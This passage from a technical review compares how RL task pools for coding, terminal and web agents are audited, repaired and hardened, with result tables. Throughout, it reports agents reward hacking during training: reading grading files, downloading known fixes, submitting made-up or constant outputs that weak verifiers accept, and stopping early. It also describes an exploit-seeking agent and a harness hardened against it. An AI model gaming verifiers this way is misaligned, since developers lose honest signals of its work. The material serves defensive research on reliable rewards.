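GPT-5.6 Sol was given each task that had one of the three most common defects, together with its audit label, and wrote a stricter verifier or cleaned up the sandbox. The 283 tasks with any other defect were dropped. The model produced a repair for 98% of the tasks with weak verifiers, 98% of those whose instruction and tests disagreed, and 64% of those that leaked the answer. Leaks may be harder to repair because the task sometimes needs the file that reveals the answer. The current pool of 13,565 tasks consists of 12,440 repaired tasks (92%) and 1,125 clean ones.

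It is less clear how many of the repairs worked. Ivison and colleagues spot-checked that the containers could be built and had the software they needed, but they note that a repaired task was not necessarily graded again. The same model found the faults and wrote the fixes, so its tests may well contain weaknesses that it tends to overlook as a judge. Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions, as did the model-written verifiers in the study by Yin and colleagues that rejected everything. No reference agent attempted the repaired TMax tasks, so nothing would have caught such a verifier before training.

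Reflection tests its repairs, at least for science questions. A model rewrites a question so that the reference answer is the only correct one, for instance by stating the units or the precision. A model then attempts the new question several times, and the judge used in training grades the answers. A final review sorts the failures by whether they came from a wrong reference answer, ambiguous wording, inconsistent grading or the question's real difficulty. This testing takes little compute for a question with a one-line answer, but for a terminal task each attempt would be a complete agent session.

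### Looking for exploits

The checks described so far test the verifier only lightly, because a reference agent is trying to do the task and finds a shortcut only by accident or when it gets stuck. For its terminal tasks, Reflection therefore built an agent that is given a catalogue of known types of reward hack and tries to earn full reward with an incorrect or insufficient solution. The company removed every task on which this agent succeeded.

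The method targets false-positive rewards, which solvability checks miss. It also provides stronger evidence than the label "verifier too weak", because the verifier has actually rewarded bad work. It does not catch false-negative rewards, since a verifier that rejects everything cannot be exploited and passes this test, so the method needs to be combined with a solvability check.

The number of sound or harmless tasks the filter discards depends on how much help the exploit-seeking agent gets. An attacker that has read the hidden tests can probably fool many verifiers in ways that an agent in training would never discover. For software-engineering tasks, Reflection limits this by having its judge of test strength count a bypass only if an agent could find it from the information normally available during the task. The filter can also miss exploits, because the attacker works from a catalogue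 and has a limited number of tries, while an agent in training can keep searching for as long as the run lasts. Tasks that pass the filter are therefore safer but may still be exploitable, and Reflection continued to remove tasks when new hacks appeared during training.

Reflection originally ran the verifier for its generated terminal tasks in the same container as the agent. This setup was not robust against reward hacking, so the company moved the verifier to a separate container.

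### Leaving the selection to training

Ivison and colleagues argue against using a reference agent. Soft filtering already drops every group with equal rewards, so a task that the agent never solves can't teach it anything wrong. Their training system keeps drawing new tasks until it has eight usable groups, a procedure they call active sampling. A reference agent would be expensive to run because it has to be a much larger model, and it would also delete valid tasks that are merely too hard for it. They argue that the waste from unsolved tasks is tolerable because their 9-billion-parameter agent found a rewarded solution for roughly 60% of the tasks it drew.

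Cost is a weaker argument against filtering than it looks. The system discarded an average of five to seven all-zero groups per step. With 32 rollouts in a group and 500 steps, that makes 80,000 to 112,000 wasted rollouts in one run, about as many attempts as o3 needed for Gandhi and colleagues' entire filter. Rollouts by a small model are much cheaper than o3's, and a reference agent would not have prevented all of this waste, since some of the tasks are solvable but too hard for the small agent. But a developer only has to run the filter once, while the waste recurs in every training run.

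A more serious problem is that soft filtering relies on rewards, which may be false, so it drops an impossible task while the task is harmless but keeps it once an agent exploits it. The earlier example was a task that no agent can do as written but whose tests accept a made-up output. If no rollout submits such an output, every reward is zero and the system drops the group, as Ivison and colleagues say. But a single false-positive reward makes the group informative, so the system keeps it. If one rollout in a hundred submits a made-up output, a group of 32 has a 28% chance of containing at least one such rollout. If one in twenty does, the chance is 81%. When a group contains exactly one, that rollout gets an advantage of +0.97 and the other 31 get −0.03 each.

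Active sampling somewhat increases the share of training groups in which only exploits receive reward. Suppose that of 100 groups, 40 receive no reward at all and 6 contain only failures and exploits. The system replaces the 40 with more groups like the other 60. The exploited groups then make up 6 in 60, or 10%, of what the agent learns from, instead of 6%.

Training and filtering also form a feedback loop. Each time training reinforces the shortcut, the next group of rollouts on that task is more likely to contain it and therefore more likely to pass the filter. This continues until nearly all rollouts take the shortcut. Every reward is then 1, and the system discards the task because the rewards are equal again, but by then the agent has already learned the shortcut.

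None of this proves that soft filtering did damage in TMax. An agent has to find the shortcut first, and it may never do so if the task has a legitimate solution. But the 60% figure can't show whether there was damage, because it counts the groups in which the verifier gave a reward at least once, whether or not the agent did the work. Ivison and colleagues also repaired tasks, mainly to fix weak tests and leaked answers. Using both methods makes sense because repair deals with false-positive rewards before training, while soft filtering discards tasks whose verifiers reject every attempt.

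Verifiers that reject only some correct solutions fall between the two. Their tasks produce groups with mixed rewards, so soft filtering keeps them, and a repair that makes tests stricter may create more such verifiers. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) explains why these errors can bias training as well as add noise. A crashed session is easy to drop or repeat, but if the environment returns a false zero as a grade, training treats it as a real failure. These zeros tend to correlate with particular behaviour. For example, if long test runs sometimes exceed a time limit, an agent that tests its work thoroughly will receive more false zeros and may learn to test less.

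### What developers find during large runs

General Reasoning, the company behind Avalon-M1, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in organisations of up to nine agents that share a sandbox and a message board. The training covered 147 "environments", here meaning families of tasks with common code, such as a published pool, rather than the sandboxes of single tasks.

The developers audited these environments before training and then again every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in each round. They counted crashed sessions, searched the agents' commands for signs that an agent had read grading files or fetched a known solution, and reconstructed the three highest-scoring solutions in each environment to see what they did. They also looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, a check that takes almost no effort. Such a cluster probably means that a constant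 answer earns that score. In a task to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact program format, 53 of 225 sessions had the same score. A program that reported an error for every input earned that score, which was 75% of the best legitimate one.

Over the run, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. They sorted the problems by type, and one repository can appear under several:

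| Problem | Repositories with a fix |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed the answer or the hidden tests | 60 |
| Crashes, memory limits and stalled servers ended sessions | 49 |
| Wrong grading, wrong reference answers or impossible tasks | 34 |
| Protective measures blocked honest work, or results stayed hidden | 23 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| The agent's program handed the work to an existing tool | 15 |
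| The solution was recoverable from the sandbox or the internet | 14 |

Many of these faults are hard to find by reading a task. The most common one occurs in the messages the environment sends while the agent works, which are not part of the instruction, tests or build files. Zarov and colleagues say that rollouts revealed many types of fault before code review did.

Public task pools had such faults too. SWE-rebench V2 named the hidden tests in its feedback. SWE-Gym left the real fix in the code's version history. About a fifth of the coding tasks from MiMo (519 of 2,698) did the same, leaving a finished implementation in the repository. R2E-Gym contained tasks with an empty problem statement. In an earlier release of TMax, 982 tasks lacked a required reference program.

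That last number is relevant to the audits by language models, because GPT-5.6 Sol labelled only 177 tasks in the unrepaired TMax pool as missing something or otherwise contradicting their environment. Differences between the releases may explain the low count, but a more likely reason is that each task got only one label, so a task with both a weak verifier and a missing program would usually count as weakly verified. The repairing model then used that label to determine what to fix. It is unclear whether it also detected the missing program, although the final check of the containers may have caught some of these cases.

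Reflection reports that it collected several million tasks from open pools, vendors and its own generators, and cut them to nearly one million for a run that produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. Besides broken tasks, it removed tasks that were too easy, too hard or too similar to others, so the size of the cut does not show how many were broken. The company defines quality as zero noise in the reward and counts a task as defective for its model once it has observed a successful hack, so the pool kept shrinking between rounds of experiments. For software engineering, it started partly from open pools, including R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench V2. It says the open terminal tasks did not meet its quality bar, but does not name the pools or give numbers.

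Neither company trained a second model on the tasks it had removed or left unrepaired. Beam's scores rose during training, but they might have risen as much with more defective tasks in the pool, or with the same effort spent on something else. The reports are therefore weak evidence that filtering improves an agent. They are much better evidence that defects exist and that agents find them during training, especially the report by Zarov and colleagues, who confirmed each finding in the raw logs and give counts that others can check. Reflection's verdict on open terminal tasks deserves more caution, because the company prefers the tasks from its own generators and has a commercial interest in presenting its model as the product of unusually good data.

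### Closing the route

When Zarov and colleagues fixed tasks one at a time, agents often responded to the removal of one route to the answer by taking another. After the version history was cleaned in OpenSWE, another pool of bug-fixing tasks, agents got the code or the fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 full rewards in the audit came from material that agents had downloaded.

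The alternative is to build the sandbox and the harness so that a whole class of exploits fails on every task. Zarov and colleagues assume that an agent can change almost anything inside its sandbox, so they keep the reference answers outside it, add the hidden tests only when grading starts, and enforce the network rules from outside. Those rules had to be fairly fine-grained, because many tasks need to download software and would be impossible under a complete ban. They also adjust the score so that guesses and constant answers earn about zero.

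The FrogNano report (September 2026) describes a similar choice. Its developers hardened the harness, and exploit attempts stayed at around 2 to 3% and were blocked. The lack of an increase fits the theory, since training does not reinforce attempts that receive no reward.

Hardening takes engineering work up front but protects every task that runs on the system, including tasks nobody has audited. It can also obstruct agents that aren't cheating, so Zarov and colleagues advise developers to measure the effect of each new barrier on real rollouts. Hardening works only against exploits that involve access to something off limits, such as hidden tests, stored answers or the grading program. No barrier would have stopped the Python workaround in the backup task, which worked only because the tests never ran the C++ program.

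## Reinforcement learning on curated and unfiltered tasks compared

Neither Reflection nor General Reasoning trained a second agent on uncleaned tasks, but several research groups have made that comparison. In nearly all their experiments, the unfiltered tasks improved the agent, and cleaner tasks improved it somewhat more. The size of the difference is much less certain, because most of the comparisons changed something besides task quality.

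### Random and curated tasks in equal numbers

Yao and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained a supervised fine-tuned Qwen3-8B further with reinforcement learning, once on about 3,500 randomly drawn TMax tasks and once on the roughly 3,500 that had passed their filters. Their main runs lasted 400 steps, with 32 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task, and took about 60 hours on eight H200 GPUs. A run of that length uses each task three or four times.

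| Agent | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench-Pro | TerminalWorld-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.3 ± 2.3 | 6.4 ± 1.3 | 13.7 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.3 | 12.5 ± 1.1 |
| Random tasks | 18.6 ± 1.9 | 8.2 ± 1.3 | 23.7 ± 1.5 | 20.3 ± 0.6 | 17.7 ± 0.7 |
| Curated tasks, full recipe | 21.8 ± 2.9 | 9.7 ± 0.6 | 23.0 ± 3.1 | 23.0 ± 2.5 | 19.4 ± 1.2 |

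The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds, meaning repetitions with different random numbers.

Training on the random tasks improved scores on every benchmark and raised the average by 5.2 points, about three quarters of the 6.9-point gain from the curated tasks. That is a large share, given that only about one in four of the random tasks, or roughly 850, would have passed the filters. GPT-5.4 either found a defect in each of the other 2,650 or failed it twice. Most of the gain may have come from the 850, or many of the rejected tasks may be good enough to learn from. In the log-watching task, for example, the weak tests do no harm if the agent writes the program anyway. Training on the rejected tasks alone would help to decide between these explanations, but Yao and colleagues report no such run.

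The remaining gap between random and curated tasks is 1.7 points. With three seeds per agent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.2^2 + 0.7^2}{3}} \approx 0.80$$

which makes the gap about 2.1 standard errors wide. For samples this small, a 95% confidence interval extends about three standard errors in each direction, here from −0.8 to 4.2 points, so it includes zero. The 5.2-point gain from the random tasks is nearly seven standard errors wide and not in doubt. On Terminal-Bench-Pro the random sample even did slightly better, though a difference of 0.7 means little when the curated score has a spread of 3.1.

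The spread across seeds may also leave out variation between training runs. Yao and colleagues report a spread for the original Qwen3-8B as well, which they did not train, so that spread can only come from repeating the evaluation. If they trained each agent once and evaluated it three times, the table doesn't show how much two training runs on the same tasks would differ.

The curated run may also have had a different reward. It used the full recipe, which includes a penalty for repeating earlier turns. The system flags a turn if its command and output each have a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 with those of an earlier turn (the number of distinct tokens the two share, divided by the number of distinct tokens across both). It then subtracts 0.05 from the advantage of every token in that turn, up to a limit per rollout. This is small compared with the advantages of +2.65 and −0.38 in a group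 with one success in eight. But when all eight rollouts fail, their ordinary advantages are zero, so the penalty is the only training signal.

When Yao and colleagues tested the penalty separately, they found a noticeable improvement over rewarding results alone. They do not say whether the random run used the penalty. If it did, the 1.7-point gap measures the effect of task choice. If it didn't, a fairer comparison would be with the curated run without the penalty, which must have scored below 19.4. The filter would then account for less than 1.7 points, and possibly almost none.

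Even with identical rewards, part of the gap could come from task difficulty. The random sample still contained tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed twice, many of which an 8-billion-parameter agent will never solve. Such tasks produce groups in which every attempt scores zero. The training system of Ivison and colleagues replaces these groups, but Yao and colleagues list no replacement among the settings of their 8B runs. The random run therefore probably learned from fewer useful groups per step, and some of its deficit may come from less training rather than from learning anything wrong.

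The training set-up seems to matter more than the choice of tasks. Yao and colleagues also evaluated the 8B agent that Ivison and colleagues had trained on the whole first release of TMax, using different demonstrations and a different harness. It averaged 14.6, which is 3.1 points lower than the agent trained on random tasks from the same pool. That difference is nearly twice the gap between the agents trained on random and curated tasks.

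A similar caution applies to curated pools from elsewhere. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) assembled a new pool for reinforcement learning and trained an 8B agent on demonstrations and then on that pool. It beat their best 8B agent trained in a single stage, on average over seven benchmarks. This is evidence for adding reinforcement learning, but it does not isolate the effect of curation, because the agent it beat had no second stage. When Yao and colleagues tested the project's agent OpenThinker-8B-RL on their four benchmarks, it averaged 17.8, nearly the same as their own agent trained on random TMax tasks.

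### A quarter of the pool against all of it

Yao and colleagues also compared their curated subset with the whole first release of TMax. They trained models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters from the newer Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 families, using the same base models, harness and training algorithm as Ivison and colleagues. The algorithm, DPPO, is a variant of GRPO that ignores tokens whose probabilities differ clearly between the training software and the software that generates rollouts.

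Training on the subset, which contained under 30% of the tasks, improved agents more than training on the whole pool. Yao and colleagues report that the average gain over the base model was 106% larger on Terminal-Bench Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Ratios of this kind are hard to interpret when some of the improvements are small. For example, training on the current version of TMax raised the four models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 3.4, 9.1, 9.1 and 0.3 points, from the smallest model to the largest. A hypothetical rival pool might produce gains that are 10% larger for the first three models and a gain of 1.2 points for the 27B model. The 27B model's gain would then be 300% larger than with TMax, although the difference of 0.9 points is less than one task on this benchmark. The four percentages would average 83%, but the rival's total gain in points would be only 14% larger.

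Yao and colleagues write "on average", which could refer to any of these calculations. The difference may be modest in points. Ivison and colleagues measured a gain of 6.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for a 9B agent trained on the unrepaired pool, and 30% of that is about 2 points.

The scores being compared also come from different set-ups. Yao and colleagues took the scores for the whole pool from the TMax report instead of training agents on it themselves. Their own runs used containers on local machines, while the original runs used a sandbox service. Ivison and colleagues found that reducing noise in the sandbox infrastructure could allow a run to continue smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing after 300. Their untrained 9B model scored 41.9 on Terminal-Bench Lite with an earlier version of their harness and 49.4 with the final version. This difference of 7.5 points is larger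 than most of the effects that these studies attribute to task quality. Measuring each gain from a base score obtained in the same set-up would remove part of the problem, but not the effect of the infrastructure on training.

The comparison therefore suggests that discarding three quarters of the pool did not visibly harm models of four sizes, but it is only weak evidence that the whole pool is worse by any particular amount. Losing those tasks also matters less than it might seem, because runs of this length use only part of the whole pool.

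### The same pool before and after repair

Ivison and colleagues published TMax in June 2026. It had no step to check or repair its verifiers. In August, Yao and colleagues published the training results above and their audit of that release. Ivison and colleagues then revised their paper. They had GPT-5.6 Sol judge and repair the tasks, credited Yao and colleagues for the idea of using a judge, and trained Qwen3.5-9B on the pool before and after the repair.

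| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 ± 1.9 | 20.5 ± 1.7 |
| TMax before repair | 59.8 ± 1.8 | 27.3 ± 1.4 |
| TMax after repair | 65.6 ± 2.0 | 29.6 ± 1.8 |
| 3,100 tasks written and repaired by Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 27.3 ± 1.6 |

Here the ± figures are standard errors over three evaluations.

Training on the unrepaired pool improved the agent by 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench Lite and 6.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 64% and 75% of the gains from the repaired pool. GPT-5.6 Sol found only 7.7% of the unrepaired tasks clean, so an agent can learn a great deal from tasks that a strict judge would reject.

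The repair added 5.8 points on Terminal-Bench Lite, or about 2.2 standard errors, so the difference is probably real. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it added 2.3 points, about one standard error, which could easily be luck. The standard errors again come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training, although Ivison and colleagues describe the training as unstable.

The choice of which agent version to report also affects the scores. Each run was evaluated every 100 steps, five times in all, and the reported scores come from the version that did best on Terminal-Bench Lite. If all five versions were equally good and their errors independent, choosing the best would add about 2 points by luck. The untrained model had only one version, so the table slightly overstates how much training improved scores on Terminal-Bench Lite. The comparison before and after repair is less affected because both agents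 had the same advantage.

Reporting the best score from each run can also conceal harm. Ivison and colleagues did this to be fair to pools on which training collapses late. But if an agent improves for 200 steps and then gets worse because it has learned to exploit weak tests, the table shows the score at 200 steps. The result for the unrepaired pool is therefore the agent's best score, and a developer who trained for the full 500 steps might have got a lower one.

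Ivison and colleagues think the repair helped because it made the agent less likely to rely on shortcuts. This is plausible but untested, since they do not report how often either agent took shortcuts during training. Stricter tests could also help in other ways. The agent learns nothing from a task it always passes, but under stricter tests it will fail some attempts and can learn from the task again. It may also learn to work more thoroughly because the tests check more of its work. Running the repaired tests on rollouts from the unrepaired pool would show how many of the old rewards were false.

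The repair also filtered out 1,036 tasks, or 7% of the pool, including 574 with leaked answers that had not been fixed. Removing the leaks could have had a disproportionately large effect, because a leaked answer is an easy shortcut to find, but the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the stricter tests.

The last row of the table is for an agent trained on a smaller pool of tasks that Qwen3.5-9B wrote, judged and repaired by itself. This agent did at least as well as one trained on the unrepaired TMax pool, which has more than four times as many tasks, written by the much stronger Gemini-3-Pro. Ivison and colleagues give no result for the small pool without repair, so we can't tell from this comparison whether repair matters more than the quality of the model that writes the tasks.

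Comparing the two papers suggests that a weaker model may benefit less from the repair. After fine-tuning and training on the repaired pool, Qwen3-8B scored 17.8 on Terminal-Bench Lite and 6.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in tests by Ivison and colleagues. The corresponding agent from the first release had scored 17.0 and 6.0 in tests by Yao and colleagues. On these figures, the repair made almost no difference. But the two teams tested under different conditions, so this comparison is no more reliable than the whole-pool comparison.

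The comparison of training before and after repair is the best evidence from terminal tasks that defects in tasks reduce performance. One team trained the same model on nearly the same tasks with the same software, and the result was unfavourable to its own first release. The experiment does not show whether a developer should repair a pool of tasks or filter it. Ivison and colleagues did not include Yao and colleagues' curated subset in their comparisons, and the two teams used different set-ups.

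### Thirteen pools under one recipe

Ivison and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on twelve pools from other developers, using the same recipe and number of steps. The table also includes their result for TMax before repair.

| Pool | Where the tasks come from | Tasks | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 49.4 | 20.5 |
| TerminalTraj | Code repositories | 5,138 | 52.5 | 15.9 |
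| TermiGen | Short prompts | 3,556 | 54.7 | 21.2 |
| LiteCoder | Short prompts | 602 | 56.5 | 22.0 |
| OpenThinker-Agent | Instructions paired with shell commands | 5,000 | 59.4 | 22.7 |
| CLI-Gym | Altered code repositories | 1,524 | 61.6 | 24.6 |
| SETA | Question-and-answer sites | 4,567 | 59.2 | 26.5 |
| CalibForge | Web research, adjusted for difficulty | 5,431 | 59.9 | 26.5 |
| Terminal-Lego | Question-and-answer sites | 15,048 | 63.2 | 26.5 |
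| RST | Seed tasks, rewritten repeatedly | 37,484 | 63.4 | 27.3 |
| SWE-Smith | Bugs added to code repositories | 59,136 | 60.2 | 27.3 |
| TMax before repair | Nine lists of task features | 14,601 | 59.8 | 27.3 |
| Endless Terminals | Generated, then solved by o3 | 2,492 | 62.0 | 28.4 |
| Facet | Existing repositories or questions | 6,020 | 61.3 | 28.8 |
| TMax after repair | Nine lists of task features | 13,565 | 65.6 | 29.6 |

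The standard errors are about 2 points on Terminal-Bench Lite and between 1.1 and 1.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, small enough to separate the top of the table from the bottom but too large to rank the pools near the top. The eight pools from SETA downwards, counting TMax once in its repaired form, lie within about 3 points of one another on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Ivison and colleagues developed their recipe while training on TMax, which may have favoured that pool.

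Training on each pool raised the agent's scores on both Terminal-Bench Lite and Terminal-Bench 2.1, except that training on TerminalTraj lowered the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 20.5 to 15.9.

The drop is about 2.3 standard errors. If none of the pools had any effect, at least one of thirteen agents would fall that far by chance about one time in seven, so the drop is probably real but could be chance. On Terminal-Bench Lite the same agent gained 3.1 points, of which about 2 could come from choosing the best of five versions. Terminal-Bench Lite gives partial credit and Terminal-Bench 2.1 does not, so an agent that had learned to do part of a job and then declare it finished might gain on Lite and drop on 2.1. Ivison and colleagues do not report examining the agent's rollouts, so this explanation is a guess.

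TerminalTraj also had the worst audit result of the three pools that GPT-5.4 graded for Yao and colleagues. The scores of those pools line up neatly with their share of clean tasks:

| Pool | Clean, according to GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 52.5 | 15.9 |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 54.7 | 21.2 |
| TMax before repair | 35.8% | 59.8 | 27.3 |

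Three pools are weak evidence, because they would fall into the expected order one time in six even if audit results were unrelated to training results. The pools also differ in much besides their verifiers. TMax's tasks are spread evenly over nine fields, while more than 60% of TerminalTraj is software engineering. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview needed an average of 31.5 turns for a TMax task and 15.1 for a TerminalTraj task. The order also depends on one judge's figures. With GPT-5.6 Sol's figure of 7.7%, TMax would drop below TermiGen.

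Ivison and colleagues suggest that some of the weaker pools were too easy, because the agent took fewer turns per task on them or its number of turns collapsed during training. On TMax it stayed at 25 to 30. Weak verifiers could produce the same pattern, since an agent that can earn its reward with a made-up output file doesn't need 30 turns.

Before its repair, TMax already had difficult tasks and an even spread of fields, yet it tied with RST and SWE-Smith on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and would have come eighth of thirteen on Terminal-Bench Lite. After the repair, it came first on both. The differences are within the noise for many of the pools it overtook, but they suggest that variety and difficulty gave TMax no clear lead while its verifiers were weak.

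Size does not explain the ranking either. SWE-Smith, with 59,136 tasks, did no better than Endless Terminals, with 2,492. The o3 check used for Endless Terminals does not remove weak tests, so the pool's good result is hard to explain if weak verifiers alone determine the ranking. Auditing that pool with the same judge and rubric as the other three would provide a useful fourth data point.

Raoof and colleagues also compared several task pools for reinforcement learning, and Ivison and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the choice of pool can significantly affect the finished agent. They also report that reinforcement learning did not significantly improve the first OpenThinker agent over the fine-tuned model it started from. That agent trained on tasks derived from NL2Bash, a collection of short instructions paired with shell commands. Ivison and colleagues attribute the result to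 the simplicity of the tasks, not to faulty verifiers.

### Generated websites

Agents that use websites can also learn from generated tasks, as terminal agents do. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied these web agents in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*. A language model generated 500 sites in six fields, including shopping, banking and healthcare. Each site has 15 to 30 pages, a database and a set of tasks. The simulator checks the database to determine whether a task succeeded. The sites originally averaged 12.4 defects each, including dead links, missing buttons and products with different prices on different pages.

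Zhang and colleagues measured quality by the share of feasible tasks, meaning those for which a search could find a sequence of actions that meets the goal. On the raw sites, 48.6% of tasks were feasible. Simple automatic rules, such as checks for dead links and invalid data, raised this only to 53.2%. A full process of checking and repair, which combined rules with four language-model judges, raised it to 94.8%. Surprisingly, people completed fewer tasks on the sites checked only by rules (27.2%) than on the raw sites (36.9%), so removing easily detected defects evidently does not guarantee a more usable site.

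The agent was tiny by current standards, with fewer than 10 million parameters. It could only choose among the links, buttons and fields on the current page. Zhang and colleagues trained it with PPO for a million steps, then tested it on three existing benchmarks: part of WebArena (tasks on realistic websites), WebShop (a simulated shop) and MiniWoB++ (short browser tasks). The figures are success rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.

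| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 11.9 ± 2.3 | 30.4 ± 2.5 | 39.8 ± 2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, raw sites | 12.4 ± 2.4 | 29.6 ± 2.5 | 38.9 ± 2.8 |
| Verified sites, reward for success only | 14.7 ± 2.5 | 37.2 ± 2.8 | 48.5 ± 3.1 |
| Verified sites, reward also for progress | 18.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 3.0 | 55.4 ± 3.1 |

Reinforcement learning on the raw sites did no better than imitation of demonstrations from generated sites. Training on the verified sites instead gave clearly better results on WebShop and MiniWoB++, by 7.6 and 9.6 points, but the 2.3-point gain on WebArena is within the margin of error. Rewards for progress added about as much again, so comparing the raw sites with the complete method (6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 points) overstates the effect of verification. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the agent trained on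 the raw sites received rewards for progress in this test. They also give no score for an untrained agent, so it is unclear from the table whether training on the raw sites made the agent worse.

These effects are larger than those in most of the terminal experiments, and the training method may be one reason. With progress rewards, the agent received at each step

$$r = S + 0.5\,\Delta\Psi - 0.2\,\epsilon - 0.01$$

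where $S$ is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise, $\Delta\Psi$ is the change in the weighted share of intermediate goals met, and $\epsilon$ is 1 if the simulator rejects an attempted change to the database. On an impossible task, $S$ never becomes 1, and an agent that keeps trying for the maximum of 40 steps loses 0.4 in step costs.

With GRPO and a simple success reward, the agent learns nothing from a task that no rollout can complete. But PPO's second network estimates the expected reward from the instruction and the page alone. A site with a broken submit button may look just like one that works. The network then predicts a success that cannot happen, and training discourages whatever the agent did, including the right steps. Impossible tasks could therefore do more harm in this study than in training with GRPO. A small agent that starts with little knowledge of the web is also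 more vulnerable to bad rewards than a language model that already has most of the skills it needs.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of their process one at a time and tested the resulting agents on the same new sites. With the complete process, the agent succeeded on 58.7% of the tasks. Without the feasibility check, only 75.6% of the tasks were feasible and the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%.

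In another test, Zhang and colleagues switched off the rules that stop the simulator from making invalid changes to the database. The share of feasible tasks hardly changed, at 93.9%, but the share of database updates that broke a site rule rose from 2.8% to 14.3%. The agent's success rate fell from 58.7% to 48.1%. The tasks were still feasible, so the drop must have come from the simulator responding wrongly to the agent's actions and, since the rewards depend on the database, from rewards that no longer matched the agent's progress.

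Finally, they put single types of defect back into verified sites and trained the agent on each damaged version. This design is stronger than a comparison of raw and verified sites because only one kind of fault changes at a time. The most frequent defects were content errors, such as placeholder text or a price in the wrong format, and many had little effect on the agent. The largest losses came from rarer defects that made a task impossible, such as a missing submit button or a form the agent could not open. Broken navigation did a lot of damage when it cut off a page the agent needed, and faulty database updates were harmful because they distorted the rewards for progress.

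## The effect of the number and variety of tasks

Filtering leaves fewer tasks for training. Yao and colleagues removed three quarters of TMax to get a cleaner pool. If agents learn more from larger and more varied pools, losing those tasks could cancel out the benefit of more accurate rewards.

### The case for very large pools

One argument for a large task pool is that nobody can list in advance everything users will ask of an agent, so training should cover as wide a range of work as possible. A large pool also makes memorisation less useful. An agent can learn what each answer looks like if it sees the same 500 tasks over and over, but it has to learn something more general if it never sees a task twice. Finally, the supply of useful tasks shrinks during training, because as the agent improves it solves more of the easy tasks on every attempt and learns nothing more from them. Only a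 pool with many tasks at every level of difficulty will still have enough suitable ones near the end of a long run. On this view, a larger pool is worth having even if some of its tasks are broken, especially if many of the broken tasks give every rollout the same reward and so have no effect on the agent.

In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly from Alibaba, describe what was, to their knowledge, the largest collection of software-engineering tasks taken from real projects. They started with 33.3 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 2021 to 2025. They dropped those that were very large or had no tests, and favoured those linked to a written report of the problem, which left about a million candidates. An agent then turned candidates into tasks by setting up each project in a container and writing a script to serve as the verifier. This produced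 807,693 tasks in many programming languages, from more than 52,000 projects.

A pool of this size is still heavily filtered. It contains about 2.4% of the original pull requests, and every verifier script had to fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code. If a script did not, the agent that wrote it saw the result and tried again, which raised the success rate on a separate set of pull requests from 82.6% to 94%. A script can also pass this check without testing anything, by searching the source code for the line that the correction added, so Chen and colleagues had a language model inspect each script and reject any that did this. In a test on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two versions in 85.0% of cases, and scripts that also passed the inspection in 77.8%. The inspection therefore rejected about one in twelve of the scripts that had passed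 the first check.

Chen and colleagues report that many defects remained, including ambiguous descriptions, containers that do not match the requirements, and tests that reward wrong solutions or reject right ones. To measure the problem, they built a judge that agreed with human labels 78.7% of the time. The pool has 38 times as many tasks as SWE-rebench, an earlier collection of bug-fixing tasks, and the judge found about the same share of good tasks in both. If the judge is right, a developer can increase the number of tasks without lowering their average quality. Scale also makes strict filtering practical. A filter that keeps 24% of the tasks, as Yao and colleagues' did, leaves 3,500 tasks from TMax but would leave about 196,000 from this pool.

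However, automatic building narrows the variety of tasks. The model that Chen and colleagues trained for this job succeeded on 85% of the Python projects in their test and 57.5% of those in C or C++. A C or C++ task is therefore about a third less likely than a Python task to enter the pool. Any filter that favours tasks that are easy to set up or check will shift the mix in a similar way.

The evidence that all these tasks produce a better agent is less direct. Chen and colleagues report that further training on data from the pool improved a model's results on SWE-bench Verified, and that the verifiers gave a stable reward in reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, trained with their method, scored 75.3% on that benchmark. But many things went into that one finished flagship model, so we can't tell from its score whether 50,000 of the tasks would have done just as well.

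### How many tasks a run uses

The number of tasks in a pool matters only if training is long enough to use them. The main 8B run by Yao and colleagues sampled tasks 12,800 times over 400 steps, so the agent saw each of the 3,500 curated tasks about 3.7 times and attempted it about 29 times in total. On the full first release of TMax, which has more than 14,000 tasks, the same run would have ended before drawing every task once.

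In the standard run of Ivison and colleagues, the agent learned from 4,000 groups of rollouts. The next table shows this number divided by the size of each of several pools they compared, and by the size of SWE-Universe, which they did not train on.

| Pool | Tasks | Useful groups per task in a standard run |
|---|---|---|
| LiteCoder | 602 | 6.6 |
| CLI-Gym | 1,524 | 2.6 |
| Endless Terminals | 2,492 | 1.6 |
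| Tasks written by Qwen3.5-9B | 3,100 | 1.3 |
| TMax after repair | 13,565 | 0.29 |
| RST | 37,484 | 0.11 |
| SWE-Smith | 59,136 | 0.07 |
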